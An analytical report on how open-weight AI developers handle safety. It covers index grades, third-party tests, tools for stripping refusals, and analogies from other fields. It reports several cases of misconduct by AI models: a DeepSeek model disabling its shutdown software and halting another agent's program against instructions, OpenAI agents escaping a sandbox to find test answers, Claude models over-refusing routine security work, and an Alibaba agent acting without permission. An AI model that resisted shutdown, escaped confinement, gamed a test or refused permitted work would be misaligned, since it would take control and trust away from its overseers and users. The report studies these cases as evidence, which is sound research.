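| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F |

Of the nine companies, only Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had no published safety framework. Having a framework doesn't guarantee good conduct. xAI has one but scored below Z.ai and Alibaba overall, partly because of Grok's sexualised images.

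Z.ai and Alibaba failed on risk assessment, which covers the tests a company runs and documents. They each got a C- on current harms, ahead of both Meta and xAI. That grade depends more on how the models behave, since it includes standard safety tests and the company's record of incidents. The reviewers thought Alibaba's test results were better than expected. They also gave it credit for disclosing its models' misaligned tendencies and for properly handling an incident in which an agent acted without permission. Z.ai and Alibaba seem to do more about safety than they document. DeepSeek and Mistral did badly in both areas, so poor documentation is less of an excuse for them.

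The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a secretive company from a negligent one, because it relies mainly on public information. It tries to fill the gaps with a survey, which Z.ai and Meta answered but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. A few of the 37 indicators also measure something other than how careful a company is. Companies get credit on one for answering the survey and on another for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. A third measures whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which is close to impossible once users have the weights.

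All five open-weight developers in the index failed on existential safety, which includes plans for aligning and controlling very advanced AI, but no company got more than a D+. The index therefore gives little evidence that careful companies have solved the problem of misaligned goals and that open-weight developers are refusing to copy them.

Reviewers for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), were more favourable to the Chinese companies in one respect, praising several practices that Chinese rules require, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. A company that follows such rules is taking precautions even if it doesn't care about the risk.

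### Tests of GLM-5.2

Outsiders can learn more about a model by testing it than by reading about it, and open weights make testing easier. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and about as good at hacking as the Claude model Anthropic had released four months earlier.

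The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons, and the model refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, had published no safety framework for the model and did not answer a reporter's questions about it.

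CAISI's results suggest that Z.ai had done some safety training, but not enough. CAISI first gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI disguised them with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten tasks in which it had to turn a known flaw in browser software into a working attack, without stating any bad intent. It never refused these, so an attacker only has to avoid stating a malicious purpose.

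In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions much more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese ones. This result is better than SaferAI's, probably because the two groups asked different questions. Z.ai also seems to have protected the model better than most against hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take control of an agent. None of the 31 public attacks CAISI tried succeeded. Hijacking harms the customer directly, so even a developer with no interest in wider risks has a reason to prevent it.

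The comparison with American models is less fair to Z.ai than it looks. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters in place, but it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. That is the right way to measure what an attacker could get from each model, but a poor way to measure how hard each company tried. Z.ai can put filters around the version it hosts, which CAISI did not test, but no developer can force a filter on people who run the weights themselves.

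### Signs of improvement

Z.ai was more cautious with its next model. In August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai would use the two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, while selected security partners had early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). None of the ten documents from 2025, including Z.ai's own, had mentioned a staged release like this.

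Two weeks is a short delay, and Z.ai had partly created the danger by training the model on hacking tasks. Announcing that a model is dangerously capable is also good advertising. Someone with the weights could soon remove any refusals the company added in those two weeks, although the partners could use the time to find and fix flaws in their own software. Even so, a developer who gave the risk no thought would have released the weights at once.

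DeepSeek also seems to have improved. In September 2025 NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, warned that security shortcomings in three of the company's models might endanger developers, consumers and national security. In October 2026 a Beijing company called Fangcun AI ran 34 tests on the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for behaviour such as exceeding instructions or evading human oversight. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including scenarios about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that it came close to or matched leading closed models in several areas.

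Fangcun's tests are especially relevant because most of them concern alignment, whereas SaferAI's and most of CAISI's concern misuse. When Fangcun warned the model that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. In a separate long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. The model also often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

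When Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, it disabled the software in only 2 percent of tests. Adding an instruction like this is an alignment technique that takes almost no effort, but whoever runs the model has to think of it, and a careless business would not. The developer can make up for this only by training the model to behave well without being told.

Fangcun received no money or special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Fangcun develops safety products, so it benefits from public concern about safety, but this gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate DeepSeek's progress.

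Other evidence on the trend is mixed. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that frontier models' safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In October it covered a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on offensive hacking in Moonshot's Kimi models, and DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents. DeepSeek, which had scored an F in the safety index only months earlier, was working on one of the alignment problems for which Karnofsky hoped careful companies would spread easy-to-adopt remedies.

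### Companion filters

Some developers publish safety filters separately from their models, including Alibaba (Qwen3Guard), IBM (Granite Guardian) and NVIDIA (NemoGuard). Anyone can download these filters for free and run them alongside a model to check requests and answers. In 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a small filter that screens text and images against rules written in ordinary language. Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size.

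These filters do a similar job to Anthropic's classifiers, but the person running the model decides whether to use one. A bank has good reason to filter its customer service chatbot, which could otherwise embarrass it, but someone who wants help with a weapon will leave the filter off. The filters would also be little help against a model that hides its goals, because they check only what the model is asked and what it answers.

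Nobody seems to know how many people use companion filters. A developer can count downloads, but someone who downloads a filter may never run it, and open-weight models often run on private computers that outsiders can't observe. The filters are free, but the extra computing power needed to run one may discourage some users.

A company that builds a safety filter and gives it away is not wholly indifferent to safety, although it may mainly want to make its models more attractive to businesses. Whatever the company's motive, Casper and colleagues' count leaves out some real safety work, because they excluded safeguards that users can easily switch off.

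### Other explanations for the gaps

Open-weight developers have an excuse that closed developers lack, because users can remove whatever safeguards they add and share the modified versions. Casper and colleagues accept that private companies have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open-weight models, because the research is risky and the resulting safeguards can resist only limited tampering. A developer who cared about safety might reasonably spend the money on something else.

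Developers can't justify neglecting alignment training by saying that users would remove it. That excuse works better for misuse safeguards, because criminals want to remove a model's refusals, whereas hardly anyone wants a model that ignores instructions or disables its own shutdown software. People sometimes damage a model's good behaviour by accident when they fine-tune it for harmless purposes, but most users have good reason to keep alignment training intact.

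The excuse also doesn't cover every misuse safeguard. The pretraining filter in *Deep Ignorance* was cheap and hard to undo, so it would make a good test of whether open-weight developers adopt a precaution that lasts. But O'Brien and colleagues published it in August 2025, after most of the ten models in the documentation review had come out. The developers of those earlier models couldn't have ignored this result, though they may have ignored earlier work on filtering.

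Chinese developers may also be short of computing power. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around an AI conference in Shanghai, relays the argument that American chip restrictions leave Chinese companies with less computing power for testing. A developer in this position would be cost-sensitive rather than careless. But the people making the argument want the restrictions lifted, so they have a motive to stress the harm. A chip shortage also wouldn't explain a failure to publish a safety framework, which takes no chips. Money was probably not the obstacle for Z.ai, which the stock market valued at about $65 billion in July 2026.

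Asia Society also found that Chinese frontier companies generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than as a research priority of their own. This comes closer to carelessness. The safety index's reviewers criticized Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the same attitude, calling it "complete passivity" to leave everything to government guidance. Such a company might ignore a free technique for years, then adopt it within weeks of a new rule requiring it.

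Expense can have little to do with whether an open-weight model gets safety training, as a modified version of DeepSeek's R1 shows. Huawei and Zhejiang University released this version, with extra safety training, in September 2025. It blocked nearly all harmful requests across 14 common categories, and its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and hypothetical reasoning stayed within 1 percent of the original's. Its success rate against jailbreaks was only a little over 40 percent. DeepSeek does not seem to have taken part, according to Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*.

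DeepSeek could apparently have made R1 refuse more requests with little loss of performance, but this doesn't prove that DeepSeek rejected the option. Huawei's team had months after R1's release to develop the method, and part of its purpose was to block politically sensitive content. Many users outside China would consider that blocking a defect. A developer might have good reasons to turn down such training and still welcome a method aimed only at preventing weapons misuse or misaligned goals.

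Some models may also have been too weak to need much protection. When American and British government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, it failed to take full control of the target software in any of 41 hacking tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, took full control in 20 on average, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Omitting a safeguard from a harmless model is reasonable, but a developer can only know that a model is harmless by testing it or looking at someone else's tests.

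Mistral has fewer of these excuses than most. As a French company, it does not face the chip restrictions that hamper its Chinese competitors, and it works under the European Union's AI rules. Yet it has no published safety framework and came last in the index, whose reviewers complained that its leaders play down, and sometimes dismiss, the risks of frontier AI. Mistral did build Shieldstral, a safeguard that its customers can use, so its record looks more like disbelief in the larger danger than indifference to all safety.

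## Small developers and hobbyists who remove safeguards

Open-weight models usually come with safety training already built in. Keeping it takes no money, time or skill, yet some people remove it and share the modified model. Making safeguards cheaper could not persuade these people, who are the clearest evidence that some developers would turn down even a free one.

Removing safeguards takes very little effort. The Financial Times stripped the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without special hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that removing safeguards was once a job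 for a senior employee at a leading AI lab, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it.

### Counts of altered models

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts altered language models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The team searched for keywords in several languages, looked through the accounts of 15 known producers, and used GPT-5 to classify the 17,727 candidates. This left 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safety behaviour. Other people had made 8,164 compressed copies, which run on ordinary computers. Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications against human judgement, and a keyword search can miss models whose descriptions don't mention the change.

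At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals. Sixty-one percent published only one, while 22 accounts made nearly a third of the total. Output averaged about 89 models a month until November 2025, when a new tool automated the work. It then rose to about 338 a month, so more than two-fifths of the originals date from the last four and a half months of the study.

This jump suggests that people who dislike refusals respond to how hard refusals are to remove. Suppose someone places a negative value v on a safeguard, as in the adoption model above. If the safeguard comes with the model and removing it takes effort r, they will remove it only when −v is greater than r. A hobbyist with v at −2 would remove the safeguard if r were 1 and leave it alone if r were 5. A cheap technique that is also hard to undo, such as the pretraining filter in *Deep Ignorance*, might therefore stay in many models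 whose users would not have chosen it.

One determined person can weaken this effect by removing the safeguard and sharing the resulting model, since others then only have to download it. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original. These copies are in separate accounts and on more than one website, so the model stays available even if the original disappears.

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), used a different method and counted 11,598 models without safeguards. It mapped which models on Hugging Face were derived from which others and what data their makers had trained them on, then used labelled examples to infer which lacked safeguards. A random check of 84 models found no errors. The total includes copies and merged models, so it is more comparable to the 12,360 items of all types that 10a Labs found than to the 3,471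 originals.

Lin and colleagues also counted models that never had safeguards. Their most downloaded example, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral itself released without any. Its downloads show how popular an unprotected model can be, but no one had to remove safeguards from it.

Two other figures from May 2026 point to rapid growth. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, Michigan Public reports. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the automated tool, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. This is his own count, and he has an interest in reporting a large number. The average is about 3,700 downloads per model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone would pass 13 million downloads in under five months at its usual rate.

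Altered models are a small share of those on Hugging Face, which already hosted more than 700,000 language models by June 2024. They also tend to be small. In the 10a Labs study, 41 percent of them have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits a laptop.

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Some of the people who modify these models intend the harm, so they would not keep a safeguard even if it were easier to use or someone made a better argument for it.

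### The case for models without refusals

Many people who remove refusals have other motives, and they defend the practice openly. Weidmann compares AI to a search engine, a tool that retrieves and processes information for whatever purpose its user has. He accepts that criminals will use it too. He also objects that very few companies decide what is acceptable, which he says creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever.

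The comparison with a search engine leaves out some of what these models do. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, has seen altered models cheerfully praise a user's idea of building a bomb. He worries about how such encouragement might affect an isolated person. Models can also write and run code.

Weidmann's point about power is harder to dismiss. For their own tests, AI companies do keep versions of their models without the usual safeguards, and the public has no say in what the released versions refuse. But giving everyone the same access includes people who can't be trusted with it. Michigan Public describes a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower, and a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended Weidmann's tool to someone planning scam calls.

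A more practical complaint is that safeguards refuse too many requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers said it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. A low average refusal rate can hide this problem. If a filter blocks one query in 2,000 across all traffic, most customers will never notice, but most of the blocked queries may come from the few people who work on viruses or software flaws. A safeguard that uses almost no computing power can still seriously hinder their work.

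10a Labs found 1,643 applications built on altered models on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. It classed 25 percent as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve either good or bad purposes. The largest group was general chatbots, at 37 percent, followed by cybersecurity tools and programs for processing documents, at 16 percent each.

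Document-processing programs seldom need a model that will discuss explosives. Some developers who used altered models in these programs may have wanted to avoid false refusals, but others may have chosen whatever was easiest to install. The timing supports the second explanation. The number of applications using altered models began to grow in mid-2025, when a popular catalogue was making them easy to install, and well before the supply of such models jumped.

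### The Hugging Face investigation

The strongest example for people who defend models with fewer refusals came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had turned off the models' safeguards to test their hacking ability and confined them to a sandbox. The models escaped and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026).

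Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. Its security team had to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, many containing real attack commands, to work out what the agents had done. The team first sent this material to closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The companies' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face said these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

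The team switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers, and used it to reconstruct the attack and identify the stolen credentials. Running the model in-house also meant the team did not have to send sensitive data to another company, an advantage Hugging Face stressed in the disclosure quoted by The Stack.

The incident shows that a false refusal can hinder people who are trying to limit harm when speed matters, but it is weaker evidence for removing refusals altogether. Hugging Face described the model as GLM-5.2 and mentioned no alteration. The model's original safety training, which had not stopped it from doing technical hacking tasks for CAISI, apparently allowed this work too. Closed developers could meet the same need by giving a less restricted version to defenders whose identity they had checked.

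Nvidia cited the incident when it launched an alliance to promote open models for cybersecurity, arguing that defenders need AI they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but that open access may help attackers more than defenders in some fields. He wanted rigorous testing before release to determine whether a particular model raises the risk. Both were discussing open weights in general, and a company can support open weights without wanting anyone to remove a model's refusals.

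### Abliteration

Around the start of September 2026, a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration began selling access to a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with most of its refusals removed. The company is named after a technique for removing a model's ability to refuse. Weeks earlier, Z.ai had delayed releasing the original model's weights because of safety concerns.

Abliteration runs the altered model on its own computers and does not offer the weights for download, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). The company could therefore impose limits on every customer, which someone who gives away a model cannot do. It keeps a few limits, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm.

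Customers set most of the other rules. The company's website, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, describes a control layer that can allow, refuse, rewrite or redact each request, or pass it to someone for review. In the site's examples, a customer's rules let a security team ask for attack code but block a request for help harassing a colleague. The intended users include security testers, content moderators, AI researchers and defence contractors.

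This arrangement works well for a bank or hospital that wants to control its own staff, but it does little to stop a dangerous customer, because the customer writes the rules. Abliteration was working on measures against violence but had no robust identity checks, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. It also keeps no record of customers' requests by default, which would make abuse harder to trace.

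Devon, a co-founder, argues that defenders must reproduce what attackers do, and that the service lets them "move as fast as possible". Some security companies find such models valuable for simulating attacks, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models.

Others reacted with alarm. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, said that models without refusals were like sociopaths and predicted that people would use them to cause harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations was troubled that an American company could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. The investor and podcast host Ejaaz Amahadeen expected a grey market of companies offering the same model without its safeguards.

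A small market of this kind already existed. Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, had commissioned an altered version of a Mistral model that reportedly refuses only 2.2 percent of requests. Muah.AI, a service that Lin and colleagues studied, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

These businesses complicate the claim that people who remove safeguards don't respond to cost. Abliteration sells a model without the usual refusals and would lose most of its sales if it kept them. It responds to cost in that sense, but cheaper safety training would not change its decision. Hobbyists who give their models away have less to lose, so they are better evidence that some people would refuse a safeguard however cheap it was. Abliteration's remaining prohibitions show that a company founded to remove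 refusals may keep some, whether out of conscience or from fear of the law and bad publicity.

### Small firms that build on existing models

Most small firms have no such complaint about refusals. A company that makes a booking assistant or a tool for summarising contracts usually rents a model from a large developer or downloads an open one, and the safety training comes with it. A company that never thinks about misuse will probably leave that training in place, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts about careless developers.

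Lin and colleagues identified the models behind 188 web applications listed in directories of AI tools. Fifty-two of the applications used at least one model without proper safeguards. The directories may not represent small firms in general, but even in this sample, most applications apparently used only models with some protection.

A firm can still introduce new dangers by giving a model access to email, files or payments, and the original developer's tests may not cover those dangers. Small firms publish little about such risks. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks for frontier AI, more than double the number at the start of the year, according to Bengio and colleagues. These frameworks mostly concern companies that build the most capable models, and a firm with five employees would have little reason to write one.

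Model cards are a fairer measure, because anyone can write one. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 6,392 of the 20,455 accounts with uploaded models had written a card for at least one. The models with cards received 90.5 percent of the downloads, so most undocumented models were probably experiments that few people used.

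The survey is old, and a model card may not mention safety, but the survey still suggests why so much documentation is missing. A card is a short text file, so money can't be the main obstacle. A principled objection is also unlikely, since a card doesn't restrict what a model does. The simplest explanation is that a student or hobbyist who uploads an experiment doesn't expect anyone to read about it. For a firm with paying customers, a lack of staff is more plausible, because someone has to design and run a safety test before anyone can describe it.

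Missing documentation also hides deliberate changes. Lin and colleagues describe one model whose card has no information about safeguards, although its maker had trained it on a dataset known to contain harmful content. Someone who builds a product on such a model could remove a safeguard without knowing it.

### Limits on use and alignment

A refusal stops a model from doing what its operator wants, so a person who removes refusals could say they are making the model better aligned by Christiano's definition. Abliteration promises "AI that does what you allow and nothing you don't" on its website. The second half fairly describes what alignment researchers want, and a model that deceived customers or ignored their rules would break that promise.

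Weidmann's reasons also apply only to limits on use. Someone who distrusts AI companies' values has no reason to want a model that lies about its work, and may have more reason than most to want one that obeys them. The counts of altered models are therefore good evidence that some people would reject a free safeguard against misuse, but much weaker evidence that the same people would reject a free technique for preventing hidden goals. They would probably leave such a technique alone if it came with the model and did not make the model refuse requests.

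In practice, the two kinds of training may be hard to separate. Abliteration says its method leaves everything else unchanged. But the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reports that removing refusals from the largest models is uncertain, can reduce their performance, and can make them behave significantly differently from the originals. If so, a hobbyist who wanted only a more obedient model might also damage its honesty, and might not notice.

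Some fine-tuning experiments support this concern. Bengio and colleagues describe models that were trained to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. But training a model to do harm is different from removing its refusals, so the result may not carry over. The helpful-only version of GPT-5 deceived more often than the public version, but this comparison is also imperfect because OpenAI trained it to be helpful-only from the start. A direct test would measure deception and obedience in the same model before and after removing its refusals. If removal did increase deception, people who share Weidmann's views would have their own reason to use a more careful method, as long as they knew about the result.

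## Whether free precautions are adopted in other fields

Karnofsky's reply and the objection it answers make opposite assumptions about whether people take precautions that are almost free. Few alignment techniques have been cheap for long enough to test either assumption. Other fields have had cheap precautions for decades, and researchers have measured how many people use them. Four examples are web encryption, hand washing in hospitals, seat belts in the United States, and a fix for Log4j, a widely used piece of software.

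### Web encryption

HTTPS is the encrypted version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. Without it, anyone who controls part of the network between a visitor and a website can read or alter the data they exchange. To offer HTTPS, a site's operator needs a certificate, a digital document in which a trusted organisation vouches that the operator controls the site's address.

In 2015, the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic website certificate, according to Aas, Barnes and colleagues in *Let's Encrypt*. Administrators often took over an hour to install one, and they had to repeat the work whenever it expired. That December, the nonprofit service Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates to the public. Software on the site's server automatically proves who controls the address, installs the certificate and renews it.

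Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that the encrypted share of page loads in Google's Chrome browser rose from 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020. For Firefox, Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues (2025) report in *The State of https Adoption on the Web* that the share rose from under 30 percent in 2014 to over 80 percent by the end of 2024, though they warn that this older way of counting misses some encrypted loads. In their newer count, which covers more than 140 million Firefox users in early 2025, only 2.4 percent of page loads were unencrypted visits to public sites. Another 5.5 percent went to local addresses, such as home routers, which can't easily get a certificate.

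Measuring HTTPS adoption by page loads gives most of the weight to popular sites. For *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (2018), Mirian, Thompson and colleagues scanned the million most popular sites in August 2017 and found that 60 percent of the top 10,000 supported HTTPS, but only 45 percent of the rest.

#### Price, automation and warnings

A company called StartCom began giving certificates away in 2011, before Let's Encrypt did, but only to non-commercial sites, and it charged for cancelling a certificate that was no longer safe. Four years later most page loads were still unencrypted. This is a poor test of whether removing the price is enough, since businesses still had to pay. Aas and colleagues argue that free certificates and automation depend on each other. Nobody could afford to issue millions of free certificates by hand, and a hosting company could hardly set up encryption for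 every customer if each certificate meant another payment.

Mirian and colleagues came closest to separating the two effects. They opened accounts with hosting companies to see what a small customer had to do to get encryption, then compared this with how many of each company's less popular sites had it.

| Where the site ran | How the operator got encryption | Less popular sites with HTTPS, August 2017 |
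|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Free and automatic | 80.6% |
| OVH | Free and automatic | 49.2% |
| Linode | Operator found and installed a certificate | 48.5% |
| Hetzner | Free on request | 42.8% |
| Operator's own servers | Operator found and installed a certificate | 25.4% |
| GoDaddy | Mostly for a fee | 23.8% |

GoDaddy's low figure suggests that price mattered, but operators who ran their own servers did hardly any better, even though they could get a free certificate from Let's Encrypt. Automation may explain Cloudflare's lead, although it doesn't seem to have helped OVH. The customers also differed. Some may have chosen Cloudflare because they wanted encryption, and Linode rents out bare virtual servers, which attract people with technical skills.

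Making encryption easier for operators to set up had no visible effect by itself. Let's Encrypt's software could set up HTTPS with a simple command on some kinds of server, yet Mirian and colleagues found that sites on those servers were no more likely to have it. An operator who never thinks about encryption won't type even a simple command, but will still get encryption if their host switches it on for everyone. In *No domain left behind*, Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues (2016) found that in its first year Let's Encrypt was already spreading through the cheaper end of the hosting market, where many such operators are.

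Let's Encrypt doesn't account for the whole rise in encryption. Aas and colleagues followed 141,000 sites that stayed popular from 2015 to January 2019. The number without encryption fell from about 62,000 to 20,000, but only about 30,000 of the sites were using Let's Encrypt at the end, so at least some of the 42,000 that added encryption must have used another provider. The head of the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt says in *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) that it can't claim all the credit.

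Browser makers deserve some of the credit for the spread of web encryption. In January 2017 Chrome began to mark unencrypted pages as "Not secure" if they asked for a password or card number. By April the share of visits that went to such pages had fallen by 23 percent, according to Chromium Blog's *Next steps toward more connection security* (2017). Encryption was already spreading, so some of that fall would have happened without the warning. Google also ranked encrypted sites higher in its search results, and browsers kept some new features for encrypted pages only. Kerschbaumer and colleagues don't try to determine which of these causes mattered most. In the adoption model described earlier, all of them raise the penalty for not encrypting.

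#### The sites that still hold out

Progress on encrypting page loads has been slow since 2020. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads and found that for many of them the switch to encryption "isn't disproportionately hard, but simply has not received attention". These companies were careless, because they had ignored a free precaution for about ten years, apparently without objecting to it.

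Google responded with a stronger warning in October 2026, when Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. Nearly 95 percent of desktop users see no such request in a given week, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026). Google could add this request because so few unencrypted sites were left. If half the web had still been unencrypted, the requests would have driven people to another browser.

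Some of the remaining gap has causes other than carelessness. In the Firefox data, 98 percent of page loads in Denmark are encrypted but only 51 percent in Sudan, although certificates are free in both. Kerschbaumer and colleagues think the poorest countries may need more support.

Website visitors also neglect free protection. Firefox has an optional setting that encrypts every connection it can and requires the user's approval before opening a page without encryption. Only about two million people have ever turned it on, and about a third of them turned it off again.

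### Hand washing in hospitals

Clean hands keep hospital staff from carrying infections from one patient to the next. Soap and alcohol rub are cheap, and the nurse or doctor who uses them pays nothing. Yet *Systematic review of studies on compliance with hand hygiene guidelines* (Erasmus et al., 2010), which covered 96 studies in industrialised countries, found that staff cleaned their hands a median of 40 percent of the times guidelines told them to. WHO's *Infection prevention and control* gives an average compliance rate of 59.6 percent for intensive care units up to 2018, with extreme differences between rich and poor countries.

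Most such figures come from observers who watch staff at work. *Validity of hand hygiene compliance measurement by direct observation* warns that this method can bias the results. People probably wash more often when they know someone is counting, so the true rates may be lower.

Handwashing costs no money, but it takes time. If a nurse should clean their hands 100 times in a shift and each time takes 20 seconds, that takes more than half an hour away from patients who may need help urgently. *Health Care Workers' Adherence to Hand Hygiene Guidelines in Emergency Surgical Room* found 41 percent compliance in one hospital. It suggests that emergencies and exhaustion lower the rate and that staff are more careful when senior doctors are around. Staff also can't always wash their hands, because a third of the world's health facilities lack hand hygiene supplies where staff treat patients, according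 to PAHO's *WHO calls for better hand hygiene and other infection control practices*.

Hospital staff are also more careful when they are protecting themselves. *Utilizing the SEIPS model to guide hand hygiene interventions* reports that staff at an Ethiopian hospital cleaned their hands 87 percent of the time after contact with body fluids but only 54 percent of the time before touching a patient, when cleaning them mainly protects the patient.

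Those rates were measured after the hospital ran a campaign to improve hand washing and overall compliance rose from 9 percent to 72 percent. Lectures alone would probably not have done this, since the Cochrane review *Interventions to improve hand hygiene compliance in patient care* (2009) concluded that single short teaching sessions were unlikely to improve compliance even briefly. The World Health Organization recommends combining several measures, such as supplies within reach, training, reminders and feedback on performance.

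*Hand hygiene improvement of individual healthcare workers* followed 280 intensive care workers through another campaign, which raised average compliance from 43 percent to 59 percent. Sixty-two percent of the workers improved, 28 percent stayed about the same and 10 percent got worse. The unchanged group don't appear to have been holdouts, because they started with higher compliance than the others, at 59 percent. Hardly anyone in these averages looks like a determined refuser, since most people already washed their hands some of the time and the campaign got them to do it more often.

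In the same study, hand-washing rates rose from 63 percent to 91 percent at one hospital but only from 44 percent to 49 percent at another. Staff at both had the same reason to wash their hands, so the difference probably comes from how each hospital was run or how well it carried out the campaign.

### Seat belts in the United States

The US government has required carmakers to fit seat belts in new cars since 1968, but in 1983 only about 14 percent of drivers wore one, according to surveys by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Fastening a seat belt takes a few seconds and mainly protects the wearer, so people should be easier to persuade to wear one than to use encryption or wash their hands.

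New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear seat belts in 1984, and nearly every other state followed. Seat belt use reached about 42 percent in 1987, 71 percent in 2000 and 91 percent in 2024. Publicity campaigns, police crackdowns and dashboard alarms also contributed, and habits changed over the same years. In New Hampshire, the one state that still doesn't require adults to wear seat belts, more than 70 percent do, which is below the national rate but far above the rate in 1983.

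Regulators had first tried a technical fix. Most new cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated this so much that, before the end of 1974, Congress barred regulators from requiring it. A default can fail if it annoys people often enough, as AI developers have found with models that refuse too many harmless requests.

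People who still don't wear seat belts die in crashes more often than the lack of a belt alone would explain. About 9 percent of front-seat occupants don't wear a belt, but roughly half of the car occupants killed in crashes were not wearing one. NHTSA estimates that a belt cuts the risk of death in the front seat of a car by about 45 percent. If that were the only difference between the two groups, people not wearing belts would make up about 15 percent of deaths.

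Part of the gap exists because the surveys cover only front seats in daylight, while the deaths include back seats and night-time crashes. But people who don't wear belts are also more likely to drive drunk or speed. AI developers may be similar. One that won't use a free alignment technique has probably neglected other precautions too, which would make it more dangerous than the missing technique alone suggests.

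### The Log4j repair

Log4j is a free component that programmers add to Java software to record what the software does. In December 2021 the public learned that an attacker could take over many servers by sending them a certain line of text, which Log4j would record and then act on. Its maintainers quickly released a free repaired version. News outlets around the world reported the flaw, and the US government ordered its civilian agencies to fix it.

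Four years later, many programmers were still downloading the flawed versions. Sonatype, which runs the main public library of Java components, counted about 300 million downloads of Log4j in 2025. About 13 percent of these, or 40 million, were flawed versions.

The 40 million downloads of flawed Log4j versions overstate how many systems were open to attack, because companies' build systems download the same component repeatedly and some programs use Log4j in ways an attacker can't reach. But the repaired versions are also free, so nobody needs to use a flawed one to save money.

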